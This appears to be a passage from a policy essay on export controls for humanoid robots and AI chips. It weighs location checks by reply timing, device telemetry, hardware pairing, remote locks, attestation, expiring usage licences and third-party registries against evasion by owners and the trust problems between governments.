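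Ukraine's government accused DJI of helping Russia, which the company denied. DJI offered to ground all its drones in Ukraine by geofencing the country (Fortune, 2022). That would have grounded Ukrainian drones along with Russian ones, since a geofence restricts drones by location, regardless of who operates them. The company instead stopped selling to both countries, and it discontinued AeroScope, its drone-detection system, in 2023, according to PetaPixel's *AeroScope Discontinued* (2023).

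Soldiers have a much stronger reason than warehouse managers to disable a device that reveals where they are, so location signals would be most likely to fail on the humanoids that an export authority most wanted to find. A short-range signal like Remote ID would be of little use to a licensing officer in another country anyway, because somebody nearby has to receive it.

### Timing a reply from a chip

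Most recent work on locating exported goods concerns AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that chip export controls assume somebody can verify the end use and detect diversion after the sale, but provide no means of doing either. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed to require location checks on controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional software for data-centre customers that can show where their chips are.

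A chip's location can be checked without satellites. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance d between them is at most

d ≤ ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second, and t is the time between question and reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km:

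300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer as long as the key stays in the chip.

Estimating location from how quickly a device replies to a server suits a chip in a data centre, which has a fast wired connection and rarely moves. A humanoid on a mobile network might take 30 milliseconds to reply, which shows only that it is within 4,500 km of the server. If the server were in Almaty, in Kazakhstan, the check could not distinguish a warehouse across town from a barracks near Moscow, about 3,100 km away. Satellite positioning is far more precise outdoors, but it works badly inside buildings and is vulnerable to jamming and false signals.

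### What humanoids send to their makers

Some humanoids already send data to outside servers. In 2025 the security researchers Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that Unitree's G1 sent sensor and status data every five minutes without notifying the operator. Makris and Finisterre had earlier found a remote-access service preinstalled on the Go1 robot dog. They also disclosed a Bluetooth flaw that let an attacker within range take over several Unitree models, including the G1, and use one robot to infect others. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.

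These studies show that regular reporting from a humanoid is technically easy, but they cover one company's products at one time and do not establish what other makers collect. They also show why an export authority could not simply trust the reports. Anyone who can take full control of a robot may be able to falsify its location or disable its lock, and the owner has more time to try than any other attacker.

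The owner can also disconnect a robot that runs its control models on board, although the robot may then lose updates and features that depend on the maker's servers. A lost connection is weak evidence of diversion, because mines and secure factories have ordinary reasons to keep machines off the internet. If the robot had to connect once a month to keep working, the authority would have more information, but those customers might buy from another maker.

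### What a serial number identifies

A serial number on a humanoid's frame identifies the frame, but the owner can change the robot's computer and the model it runs. Suppose a licence covers a humanoid that moves bins, and a year later its owner installs a faster computer and a model trained to search buildings. The serial number still matches the licence, but the licence no longer describes what the robot can do.

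If the tracking device is part of the robot's original computer, someone can also replace that computer and move the body elsewhere while the original keeps reporting from the warehouse. The replacement needn't be done in secret, and Lightberry has already promised to do it with Unitree's G1.

A manufacturer could make a robot's computer harder to replace by giving each joint a secret key, so that the joint's electronics accept commands only from a computer the manufacturer has approved. An army with good engineers could replace the joint electronics too, but that is much more work than replacing one computer. The keys would also make every legitimate repair depend on the manufacturer's approval. Robotics laboratories would object most, because they buy humanoids to run their own software.

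Even perfect pairing would leave the model untracked, since the owner could still copy it to another robot.

### Who holds the off switch?

A link that lets Beijing find or stop a diverted robot in Kazakhstan would also let it find or stop a robot in an American power station. The US government already considers this an unacceptable risk. The determination behind the US import restriction warned that foreigners could take control of robots. The same FCC notice restricted foreign power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, partly because their makers could switch them off.

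China has the same fear about American products. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, after American politicians called for tracking functions in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. A robot maker would find it harder to deny this if its export licence required a remote lock.

Local attestation is one way to ease the conflict. A protected chip in the robot records which computer, joints and software are installed and signs the record with a key that the owner cannot copy. An inspector plugs in a reader on site and compares the record with the licence, so no data has to be sent over the internet. This would reveal a replaced computer, but it would not show where the robot had been between visits, and the importing state would still have to admit the inspector.

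Ansari argues that governance hardware such as the chip should be tamper-evident, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use, so that interference leaves a trace even if nobody can prevent it. This standard is realistic for robots in a warehouse that expects another inspection, but much less useful for a robot that has disappeared, because nobody can inspect it for tampering.

Another design would make permission to use the robot expire. Ansari describes a proposal for AI chips in which small security circuits hold a usage allowance that falls with each computation, and the owner needs a new licence to renew it. A humanoid could have an allowance of operating hours, which the owner would renew with a code, without needing a permanent connection. A diverted robot would then stop when its hours ran out, even if it never went online again. But the importing country would depend on a foreign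 company or government for each new code. The robot would also have to stop safely, since a two-legged machine that loses power while standing will fall, possibly onto someone.

A third-party registry would divide the power to track and lock robots. An organisation that both governments trusted would hold the serial numbers and locations, and would answer only narrow questions, such as whether a robot was still in the country named on its licence. It could refuse to lock a robot unless both governments agreed. Japan's machine-tool rule already divides authority to a small degree, because the maker holds the unlocking code but needs the exporter's consent to release it. But the maker and exporter usually answer to the same government, so they can cooperate much more easily.

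Nobody appears to have tested any of these designs on robots as an export control. Righetti and Boulanin suggest geofencing, monitoring and anti-tamper mechanisms as safeguards for robotics, citing weapons and other life-critical systems as precedent. Even for chips, some of the hardware is years away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that can meter their own computing, and that these chips would take another four years to become widespread. Attestation for robots could be quicker, because many computers already have a protected chip that can sign a record of their software, but makers would have to extend attestation to the joints.

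A registry that needed both governments' consent to lock a robot would work best against smugglers, because neither government would want to protect them. It would not work if the importing government had bought the robots for its own army through a warehouse company, because that government could refuse consent. The exporting country could still order the maker to stop supporting the robots, as Japan did with the missing Tsugami machines.
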